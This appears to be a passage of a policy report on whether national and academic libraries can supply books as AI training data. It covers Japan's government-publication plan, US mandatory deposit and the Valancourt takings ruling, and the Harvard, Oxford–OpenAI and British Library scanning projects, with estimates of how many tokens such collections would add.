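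Japan's National Diet Library presented its plan in August 2025 to a council that includes the associations of book publishers, newspapers, novelists and cartoonists. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) would get only government publications, such as white papers, survey reports and ministry magazines. This category covers any item with a national or local government body among its authors, editors or publishers, so a white paper that a commercial firm sells could count. The two institutions would sign a memorandum, and the library would then train a small LLM-jp model on its own computers to see whether it repeated long passages word for word. NII could use the text in a large model only if that risk proved small. The library promised to consult the council again before supplying anything more.

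The Swedish library's lawyers relied on the library's assurance that its models could not reproduce their training text. The Japanese library planned to test whether models could reproduce the data before releasing it. This is a better way to reassure authors, although a test on a small model may miss memorisation that would occur in a larger one.

The first results come from *官庁出版物コーパスを用いた日本語LLMの継続事前学習とその分析*, in which Yato, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing Japanese model on the library's government publications mixed with general text. The model got better at reading comprehension on official documents and no worse at general tasks, and it memorised almost none of the publications. The study confirms that NII's researchers have trained on the library's text, but it closely resembles the planned test, so it does not show that the text has gone into a large public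 model.

The models that Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) released in spring 2026 were probably not trained on text supplied by the National Diet Library. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* lists "government and Diet documents" among the sources, but thanks the library only for a list of the website addresses in its web archive. For an earlier model, NII had used such a list to collect the pages with its own software. The library therefore did not have to hand over copies, but NII could collect only pages that were still online, and so missed those that survive only in the archive.

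Japanese law gives its national library far more freedom than Spanish law gave Spain's in 2021, but the Japanese library has supplied much less because it wanted copyright holders to accept what it did. That seems wise for an institution that depends on publishers to send it books, even though they can be fined for failing to do so. As a result, Japan's public models are trained without most of the country's best-edited prose.

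### Web pages and printed books as training text

The cleaned Spanish archive contains 95 billion words, equal to about 1.2 million books of 80,000 words each. Scanning that many books would cost $19 million at Google's estimated rate. Japan's 2.5 million digitised books would hold up to 200 billion words at the same length, though many are pamphlets or children's books. That would still be a large addition for NII, which gathered about 700 billion tokens of Japanese for its 2026 models, compared with 17.8 trillion of English. Web text is cheaper to collect, but there is more reason to pay for scanning in languages with fewer web pages than English.

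The Spanish corpus has more than 200 million documents, averaging under 500 words each. Books are far longer, but MarIA's models could not have used the extra length because they processed at most 512 tokens at a time. NII's newest models handle about 65,000.

Most of the unwanted text in a web archive, such as menus and repeated pages, is separate from the good text, so software can delete it and leave the articles intact. OCR errors in scanned books occur inside sentences, so a filter must either discard good prose along with the errors or let the errors through. Japanese is especially hard for OCR because it has thousands of characters, often set in vertical columns with tiny pronunciation guides beside them.

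The Spanish crawls cover the web from 2009 to 2019, and much of their language is current and informal. Books go back much further, which helps models that read old documents but can mislead models that write modern ones. Japan reformed its spelling and simplified many characters after 1945, so a model trained on novels from the 1930s would learn forms that few people now write.

The books that Japan's national library can give away are all fairly old. At the end of 2018, Japan extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death, so works by authors who died in 1968 will stay in copyright until 2039. Government publications partly fill this gap. The library's digitisation plan for 2021 to 2025 covered ordinary books only up to 2000 but included newer official ones, which are in modern Japanese, though only in the style of government documents.

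## The United States: compulsory deposit and the constitutional limit on taking property

Unlike Japan, the United States does not pay publishers for the books it requires them to deposit. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that a demand for free copies from one small publisher was an unconstitutional taking of property. The ruling helps publishers who do not want to surrender printed copies. It would help them much less if the Library of Congress supplied the text of their books to AI developers, because that dispute would mainly concern copyright.

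### Two routes into the Library of Congress

Section 407 of the Copyright Act requires whoever owns the copyright in a work, or the exclusive right to publish it, to deposit two copies of the best edition with the Copyright Office within three months of publication in the United States. For most books, the Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, currently asks for only one copy. Foreign publishers must also send copies once their books go on sale in the country, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Mandatory Deposits*, so American law covers imported books that British law does not cover.

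A publisher that ignores the duty faces no penalty unless the Office sends a written demand and the publisher fails to comply within three months. It can then be fined up to $250 a work and charged the retail price, plus another $2,500 if it refuses wilfully or repeatedly. The penalty for a British publisher is little more than the price of the book.

Copies also arrive under section 408, which covers copyright registration. Registration is optional, but the Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* counts it as a second, "permissive" form of deposit. The applicant sends a form, a fee and copies of the work, and those copies usually also satisfy section 407. Registration gives the owner a public record of the claim, the ability to sue infringers and, in some cases, stronger remedies.

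Written demands account for a small part of the deposits the Copyright Office receives. The Office demanded 27,847 titles between October 2012 and the end of 2018, or about 4,500 a year. In the 2024 financial year it registered 424,155 copyright claims, though many were for music, photographs and other works that are not books.

The library selects which deposits to keep, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Mandatory Deposit of Copies or Phonorecords* explains that deposits may also go to other libraries by exchange or transfer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report FY 2024* puts the year's transfers to the library's collections at 578,370 works worth $57.3 million, including films, records and e-books. Separate agreements under which publishers send files instead of paper gave readers access to 766,466 e-book and electronic journal titles. The collection is enormous, but it would not give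 a developer a complete set of American books.

### The publisher that refused

Valancourt Books reissues rare and out-of-print fiction. James Jenkins and his husband run it from their home in Richmond, Virginia, and print a copy only when somebody orders one, so they had no stock to send to the library.

In June 2018 the Copyright Office demanded one copy each of 341 Valancourt books. Jenkins replied the next day that this would cost more than $2,500, which he could not afford, and offered to sell the government copies at cost. The Office dropped the titles it found were entirely in the public domain but still demanded 240. Valancourt risked up to $60,000 in fines, plus an additional $2,500 fine and the price of the books. It sued that August.

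The following March the government offered to accept electronic copies. Valancourt refused, partly because other small publishers would still face demands for paper copies and partly because it had probably lost some of its files, some of them in a burglary. A district judge ruled for the government in 2021, treating deposit as a condition that publishers accept in exchange for copyright.

### Why deposit no longer buys anything

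The appeals court reversed that decision in August 2023. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government physically takes the property, it must pay even when the loss is small or the purpose is worthy. In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2023) applied this rule to books as strictly as courts apply it to land.

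The government could avoid that rule by showing that publishers had made a voluntary exchange. The Supreme Court accepted such an exchange in 1984, when the chemical company Monsanto had to disclose trade secrets to register pesticides for sale. It rejected one in 2015, when raisin growers had to give the government part of their crop and the government argued that in return they could sell the rest. The Court said the growers already had the right to sell their own raisins.

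Srinivasan had to decide whether a deposited book was more like the trade secrets or the raisins, and he based his answer on the history of American copyright. From 1790, authors had to deposit a copy to get copyright at all. From 1909, they got it by publishing with a copyright notice, but lost it if they ignored a demand for copies. The Copyright Act of 1976 made protection automatic as soon as an author writes a work down, and it replaced the loss of copyright with fines. By 1989, authors no longer needed the notice either. Owners now gain no extra benefit by depositing a book under section 407, and the government could not name one. Registration does bring extra benefits, so the ruling does not affect the deposit requirement in section 408.

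The government had to reconcile mandatory deposit with the Berne Convention's ban on formalities. A 1988 congressional report, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Perlmutter* (2021), concluded that the two were compatible because authors who failed to deposit kept their copyright. The government later lost the case because copyright did not depend on deposit.

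The government also argued that Valancourt could have avoided the demand by giving up its copyrights. The court replied that no statute, regulation or letter had mentioned this option, and that the only published procedure seemed to involve a $125 fee. It did not decide whether the demands would be constitutional if owners could give up their copyrights for free and the option were well publicized.

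The reasoning is sound, though its practical result is odd, since requiring deposit from Valancourt became unlawful only because Congress had made copyright easier to get. The cheapest remedy would be to pay for the books. At $30 each, 4,500 titles a year would cost about $135,000. But publishers who now deposit without being asked might wait for a demand and payment.

### What changed afterwards

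The court ruled only on the demand for Valancourt's physical books and sent the case back to the district court to decide the remedy. That took until March 2026, almost eight years after the first letter. Foretek (2026), in *Judge Voids Copyright Office's Publisher Demand*, reported that the judge declared the 2018 demand unconstitutional but would not forbid future ones, and Section 407 is still in force.

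The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told Congress that it disagreed with the appeals court but would not go to the Supreme Court. It argued that most demands go to publishers that have bought exclusive rights from authors and have deliberately chosen the benefits of copyright. This distinction is weak because these publishers get their rights from their contracts with authors. Depositing a copy adds nothing to those rights, which is why Valancourt won.

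The Copyright Office's planned changes seem more likely to survive a challenge. The Office said it would let publishers deposit electronically, be flexible about hardship, and explain in its letters that the duty applies only to those who keep their copyright. The exceptions listed on its website now include works in which the publisher does not claim copyright.

Few publishers will abandon a copyright to avoid deposit. To save a $20 paperback, they would have to give up exclusive rights that may last for the rest of the author's life plus 70 years. A publisher that only licenses a novel presumably cannot abandon the novelist's copyright. If an owner abandoned the copyright in a book, any AI company could copy the book freely, but the library might never receive it.

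### Would supplying the text be a second taking?

Valancourt's victory does not establish that, when the state has compelled a publisher to deposit books for preservation, any new use needs fresh consent or payment. Valancourt objected to handing over the physical copies. Once a copy has lawfully reached the library, through registration or because the publisher chose to send it, the former owner has no property left in that copy. Section 407 provides copies for the library's "use or disposition", which is broad enough to cover lending a book, giving it away or cutting off its spine to scan it more quickly.

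A right to dispose of the paper copy does not allow the library to scan the book or send the scan to a developer. Both acts involve the copyright owner's rights, so the library would need a licence or a successful fair use defence. Judge Alsup's 2025 fair use ruling would help little with the scanning, because the library would keep the paper copy and share the files.

If that defence failed, copyright owners could sue the US government for money in the Court of Federal Claims under existing federal law, but could not get an injunction to stop the infringement. Compensation includes minimum statutory damages, generally $750 a work. If owners recovered that amount for each of a million books, the total would be $750 million, compared with $16 million to scan the books at Google's estimated rate. A developer training its own commercial model would also have to defend its own copying.

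Congress could instead pass a law allowing the library to supply the texts. Owners might claim that this took part of their copyright, but they could not simply rely on *Valancourt*, because the strict rule covers physical seizure. An author whose book went into a training corpus would still own the copyright and could still sell the book. Courts usually judge such restrictions by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Srinivasan also wrote that copyright is a benefit created by government and that Congress can attach conditions to it.

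In Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the company had no takings claim over secrets it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose them, but that disclosing secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality, could be a taking. By analogy, a court might allow Congress to make AI use a condition of registering new books, but applying that condition to a novel registered in 1995 would be much harder to defend. The analogy is imperfect because nobody promised novelists secrecy. Authors might also respond to the new condition by not registering.

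### Electronic deposits

Digital files would be more useful than paper for AI training, but the appeals court did not consider whether compelling publishers to supply them is a taking. The government would have a better case for requiring files, because a publisher that uploads an e-book keeps its own file and pays almost nothing to send the copy. In 2021 the district judge questioned how rules developed for land would apply to digital copies.

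The Copyright Office can already demand books published only online on or after 14 December 2020. Files deposited in place of paper must have no digital locks, so software could read them straight away. The Library of Congress keeps electronic deposits encrypted in a closed system, off the public internet, and says that nobody has broken its security. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, would accept more electronic deposit only with effective security, according to its *Deposit Requirements Position Paper* (2023). A plan to send the files to AI companies would give publishers much less reason to agree.

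### Property claims in other countries

*Valancourt* interprets the US Constitution, so it has no force abroad, and other American appeals courts need not follow it. In the United Kingdom, a publisher could invoke the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights, but the state may take property in the public interest if it strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. British judges also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

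In 1981, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a publisher's claim comparable to Valancourt's, against a Hesse law requiring free deposit copies. The court accepted free deposit in general but held that the law went too far by making no exception for expensive books printed in small numbers. Because the German approach depends on how heavy the burden is, the publisher of a mass-market paperback would probably lose a claim that the publisher of an art book would win. The American rule would protect both publishers. Neither court was asked whether a library could pass on the text of deposited books.

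### What the Library of Congress does with AI

In 2024 the Library of Congress adopted principles for its own use of AI, including a commitment to protect intellectual property. It uses AI to extract data from old copyright records, make maps machine-readable and find place names in bills. In October 2026 it announced a larger project, described in Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026). Staff used an Amazon model to convert 20.3 million catalogue records into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a cataloguer can find similar books and reuse their subject headings. The records contain descriptions, such as summaries and tables of contents, but not the books' full text.

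AI companies use material that the library publishes online. A Forbes article listed in *There Are More Than 120 AI Bills in Congress Right Now* (Price, 2024) called the library a "training data playground" for them. Much of the traffic was for legislative data, and programs sent 20 to 40 million requests a month to the library's website of bills and laws. Those texts raise few copyright problems. The library has also been making its digital collections easier to use computationally, but it has announced no programme for supplying in-copyright deposits to developers.

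Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have proposed one in 2025 or 2026. They have argued instead over who controls the Library of Congress and the Copyright Office. In May 2025 President Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, and then moved to fire Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office. Between the two dismissals, Perlmutter's office released a draft report on AI training. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the office found that training on large and varied datasets will "often be transformative", but also warned about the use of copyrighted works. The Supreme Court has let Perlmutter stay in office while she challenges her dismissal.

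On 8 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would let congressional leaders appoint the Librarian and the president appoint the head of the Copyright Office. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) reports that library and technology groups fear this would politicise decisions about copyright and AI. Supporters reply that much of the Office's work is executive. In November the restructuring was still a proposal. If it became law, a presidential appointee would run the office that demands books from publishers, while an appointee of Congress would run the library that keeps them. A plan to supply deposited books to AI companies might then need the cooperation of both.

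## Out-of-copyright books: what Harvard, Oxford and the British Library have shared

Books in the public domain do not present the legal obstacles that the Library of Congress would face in supplying most of its deposited books. Technology companies have already scanned public domain books, or paid for the scanning, at Harvard, Oxford and the British Library. The disputes at these libraries have been about who may use the files.

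### Harvard's 983,004 volumes

Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006. Nearly two decades later, a team at the Harvard Law School Library retrieved the files and turned them into a public dataset (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., *Institutional Books 1.0*, 2025). Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes but supplied files for only 1,004,977. The team suspects that Google never scanned at least some of the missing volumes.

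The team checked each book's copyright status in the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps its own copy of Harvard's Google scans. The team released the text of the 983,004 volumes with no known copyright, a total of 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume.

English makes up 44% of the text, German 17% and French 14%. There is more Latin than Spanish. The team's software detected 379 languages, though it probably misidentified some short passages. About 60% of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, and more than a third from 1880 to 1910. Another 32% have no usable date, partly because the catalogue gives dates for a magazine's whole run rather than for each volume.

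The team looked for duplicates by grouping volumes whose text fingerprints matched. It rejected matches between books that were in different languages or differed in length by 15% or more. That left 41,366 surplus copies, just under 4% of the collection. The team marked these copies rather than removing them, so each user can decide whether a near-identical second edition counts as a repeat.

Google's quality score for the OCR averages 88 out of 100, and a second program produced almost the same average. Both scores are rough, since neither compares the text with the printed page. Ordinary prose mostly came out well, while tables, graphs and sheet music often turned into fragments. The team ran clean-up software on 860,000 volumes in the five most common languages, which took about five days on a single Apple computer. Once a library has scans and OCR text, preparing a usable dataset takes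 very little computing.

At launch, anyone could download the catalogue data, but users had to accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details to get the text. The team held back the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries. Cargnelutti and colleagues hoped these small hurdles would help build a community with shared norms.

*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner version released in August 2026. The team removed repeated scans, running heads and page numbers and rejoined words split at line ends, which left 217 billion tokens. The new version labels each paragraph with its language, marks passages that recur elsewhere, and separates the main text from indexes and title pages, so that developers can select only the English prose without removing the rest for historians. Tools built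 for web text often keep only English, which would discard half of this collection.

Developers have already trained models on the first version of Harvard's collection. Harvard's books supplied 97.7% of the 54 billion training tokens for TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913. The training data for talkie-1930, a larger "vintage" model, combines them with other English text from before 1931. The middle stage of training for K2-V2, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, included them as long documents. Norway's Mímir experiment could not test that use of books.

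### What Oxford gave OpenAI

Unlike Harvard's library, Oxford's Bodleian receives British legal deposits. In March 2025 Oxford announced a five-year partnership with OpenAI that included a pilot to digitise public domain works (Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had given $50 million to a group of research institutions that included Oxford.

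The pilot's main sample is a collection of dissertations. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported that there were 3,500, dated 1498 to 1884. Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* describes them as European and American doctoral theses from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so either one description is wrong or the plan changed. By the autumn of 2025, staff had made about 125,000 images of the dissertations and 429,000 files of old catalogue cards. They were also scanning thousands of books at the library's store in Swindon. They left out very old books, which specialists photograph separately, and books still in copyright.

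British deposit law does not cover foreign theses, so the dissertations probably reached Oxford by other routes. They also contain little text. Harvard's scans average about 630 tokens a page, so 125,000 one-page images would hold roughly 80 million tokens, or 0.03% of Harvard's dataset. If staff had scanned 5,000 books in Swindon, each as long as Harvard's average, those would add another 1.2 billion tokens. The library probably gains more from the project than OpenAI gains in text, because it gets new equipment, tested procedures and an audit of which of its 14 million printed items it could digitise.

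The 2025 announcement did not explicitly mention training. In September 2026 the Guardian reported on internal documents which stated that the scans had been "used to populate the OpenAI training set", according to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). Some staff, including members of the Bodleian's governance committee, worried about the library's reputation. Oxford denied having hidden the training from staff and the public. A spokesperson said the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, and that OpenAI's use of it was not exclusive. The Bodleian kept the right to publish the scans and would start doing so within months.

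Oxford did not need a rights holder's permission for any of this, and the books went back to the shelves intact. The complaint is that the university was not open about the AI training, and it seems fair. A reader who learned in 2025 that OpenAI was paying to digitise old theses might have guessed that the company would train on them, but the university should have said so in the announcement. In an AI policy issued three days after the news report, the Bodleian Libraries (2026) promise clear information about how others may use the collections, and checks on major AI partners. The policy followed a long consultation, so the news report can hardly have prompted it.

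Oxford is also funding a more open project itself. The Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a one-year project, begun in September 2026, to train a language model on collections that Oxford digitised over several decades. The team plans to publish the model, the code, the training data and a set of tests for humanities work, such as transcribing manuscripts. Outsiders could then check what the model was trained on, which they cannot do for ChatGPT.

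When OpenAI first approached Boston Public Library, the library made clear that anything it digitised would be for everyone, Fortune reported. The library is contributing old newspapers and government documents, according to Hershberger (2025), in *Libraries Digitize Works for AI Training, Public Use*. Harvard's team is preparing a newspaper dataset with the library.

### The British Library's agreement with Google

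In June 2011 the British Library announced a much larger deal, under which Google would scan 250,000 of its out-of-copyright books, published between 1700 and 1870. Google paid what it called "a substantial sum", as Lawless reported in *British Library, Google in Deal to Digitize Books* (2011). At the $16 a book estimated for Google's whole programme, scanning them would have cost about $4 million.

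The contract became public after the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, made a freedom of information request. Its analysis, *Access to the Agreement between Google Books and the British Library*, describes an uneven division of rights. Each side kept a copy of the scans. Google could index, license or sell its copy. The library could show the books on its website but had to prevent commercial use, redistribution and automated downloading. Non-profit institutions could use the material for research if they signed a separate contract with Google. These restrictions lasted 15 years, but would lapse if Google stopped offering the books free online for a certain period.

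The British Library told the blogger David Weinberger that it would consider requests for non-commercial text mining case by case (Joho the Blog's *British Library and Google deal* (2011)). An AI company could not have trained on the library's copies under those terms, even though every book was out of copyright. Google could use its own copies for purposes such as search and translation software.

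If the fifteen-year restrictions ran from the announcement, they ended in June 2026 and the British Library may already be free to release the scans. Some will stay restricted for longer if the period started when Google delivered each file. The library does not appear to have released the scans as a training dataset, but Harvard's experience suggests that it could. Cargnelutti and colleagues thank the Google Books team for helping to retrieve Harvard's volumes and clearing the way for their release, so Google might agree to do the same for the British Library.

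A complete dataset would also need the library's other scans. Microsoft had earlier digitised 65,000 of the library's nineteenth-century books, and in 2011 the library's website did not show all the digitised works in one place, as Information Today noted.

### How much text could a national library supply?

The Bodleian does not know how many of its 14 million printed items it could digitise. The table is therefore based on a guess that 10% of them are out-of-copyright volumes fit for scanning, and it also shows figures for 5% and 20%.

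The second assumption is about length. Harvard's volumes average 246,000 tokens, but they come from an academic library and run to about 390 pages each. According to Creative Bloq's *British Library digitises 250,000 books*, the British Library expected 40 million pages from its 250,000 books, or 160 pages each. At Harvard's 630 tokens a page, a book of that length would have about 100,000 tokens. A deposit library takes in pamphlets as well as treatises, so the lower figure may be closer to its average.

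For comparison, Fortune reported in June 2025 that Meta had trained a model on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Counting only the text would give a smaller total and raise the percentages below. Newer models may have been trained on more tokens, which would lower them.

| Share of 14 million items | Volumes | Tokens at Harvard's length | Tokens at the British Library's length | Share of 30 trillion |
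|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700,000 | 170 billion | 70 billion | 0.2–0.6% |
| 10% | 1.4 million | 340 billion | 140 billion | 0.5–1.1% |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 690 billion | 280 billion | 0.9–2.3% |

The estimate also assumes that OCR would work as well as it did on Harvard's books, and it counts tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Other companies' tokenizers split the same text into up to a quarter more tokens. Cleaning removed about a tenth of Harvard's tokens, and removing duplicates would cut a little more.

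So a national library's public domain books would probably add around 1% to the corpus of a large general model, and much of that would duplicate existing scans. Harvard's collection and Google's 40 million scans must already include many of the Victorian books on Oxford's shelves, and each further library would add less than the one before.

Specialised models could gain far more, as could models for languages with little text online. TypewriterLM needed only 54 billion tokens in total, which the middle row covers even at the shorter length. Cargnelutti and colleagues point out that a few million tokens can make an important difference for such languages, and 230 languages in Harvard's collection have more than a million each. A modest release from the National Library of Wales might therefore help Welsh models more than a huge release from the Bodleian could help English ones.

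### Who pays, and who may use the files

Companies that pay for scanning want something in return. The Open Rights Group accepted this in 2011 but thought 15 years too long, and preferred the seven-year limit that a European report had recommended for such partnerships. It also noted that the British Library's agreement was not formally exclusive, so another company could have scanned the same books. In practice, few companies would pay millions to repeat work that Google had already done.

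Oxford's agreement is non-exclusive in a stronger sense, since the library can publish the scans itself. But OpenAI trained on them before the Bodleian began to publish them, so the company had sole use for a while, even if the contract never promised it. Delaying publication by a year or two seems reasonable in exchange for free scanning, and a library could write the delay into the contract. A restriction that outlasts several generations of AI models is much less reasonable.

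Tarkowski and colleagues proposed a shared collection they called a "books data commons". Cargnelutti and colleagues want a similar commons in which libraries stay responsible for the source data and users send back their corrections. Harvard's dataset is a good start because it includes the code, the rights information, and both the original and cleaned OCR text.

The non-commercial licence conflicts with that aim. Glyn Moody, who writes about open content, objected in 2011 that a similar condition kept the British Library's scans out of the public domain, Creative Bloq reported. The objection applies to Harvard too. A commons should help start-ups that want to sell products, but the licence excludes them, while OpenAI and Google can obtain scans through their own agreements. Commercial use of books whose copyright has expired cannot harm their authors, so the only strong reasons for a restriction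 are to recover costs or keep some influence over how people use the data.

A commons would also need steady funding. Microsoft and OpenAI supported Harvard's first release, and Meta and the trading firm Jane Street joined them for the second. The gifts were unrestricted, which limits the donors' influence over the data, but a library that relied on them would lose its dataset team if the donors stopped giving. Governments could pay instead. Scanning 1.4 million volumes at $16 each would be a one-time cost of about $22 million, and the scans would be useful to ordinary readers as well as developers.

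### Old books and outdated views

Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that Harvard's books contain racism, sexism, colonial attitudes and errors, and that nobody should treat the collection as a balanced account of any subject. Books from the 1880s also reflect the law and science of their time. Law makes up 13% of the collection, and a model trained on it could learn rules that courts abandoned long ago.

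The language has changed too. Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured how well a small modern model could predict each book, in bits per byte, where higher numbers mean worse prediction. The typical figure falls from about 2.5 for seventeenth-century books to 1.4 for the mid-nineteenth century and 1.0 for the mid-twentieth. Some of the fall may come from better OCR on newer books, since misread words are also hard to predict.

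These books make up around 1% of a large corpus, so the old opinions in them are unlikely to dominate a general model. The risk is greater for a small model trained mostly on these books, although the makers of vintage models want that effect. Other developers can filter by date or put the year of publication beside the text, so that the model learns that a claim about medicine comes from 1885. A third of Harvard's volumes have no date, which makes this harder.

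An OpenAI spokesperson defended the use of the Bodleian's texts by saying that AI should reflect different cultures, histories and perspectives. Old library books do this only in part. Three-quarters of Harvard's text is in English, German or French, and Western libraries of the period held far more European writing about colonised peoples than writing by them. A deposit library would add little from the rest of the world, but it would broaden the range of British voices, since it took in cheap novels and parish histories that a university might never have bought.

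### The missing decades

Using only public domain books avoids most of the copyright conflict, because there is usually no rights holder to ask, pay or compete with. Hershberger quotes a Microsoft lawyer calling such data "less controversial". Some risk remains because copyright terms differ between countries. Harvard included books that are in the public domain only in the United States. A British novel published in 1925 by an author who died in 1960 is in the public domain there but stays in copyright in the UK until the end of 2030. Harvard leaves users to check whether a book is still in copyright elsewhere, but a British library releasing its own scans could not do that.

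Using only out-of-copyright books avoids the conflict but excludes nearly everything that publishers have printed in the past 95 years. The number of volumes in Harvard's dataset drops sharply in the 1930s, and Lowry-Duda and colleagues caution that the few later ones do not represent what was printed. A model trained only on these books would learn almost nothing about antibiotics, computers or the Second World War. General models can learn about these subjects from the web, but the out-of-copyright collections lack the long, edited books on them that developers have been buying second-hand and cutting apart.

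Most of the books those developers buy have ISBNs. The earliest books with ISBNs date from around 1970 and will not enter the public domain in the United States until about 2066.
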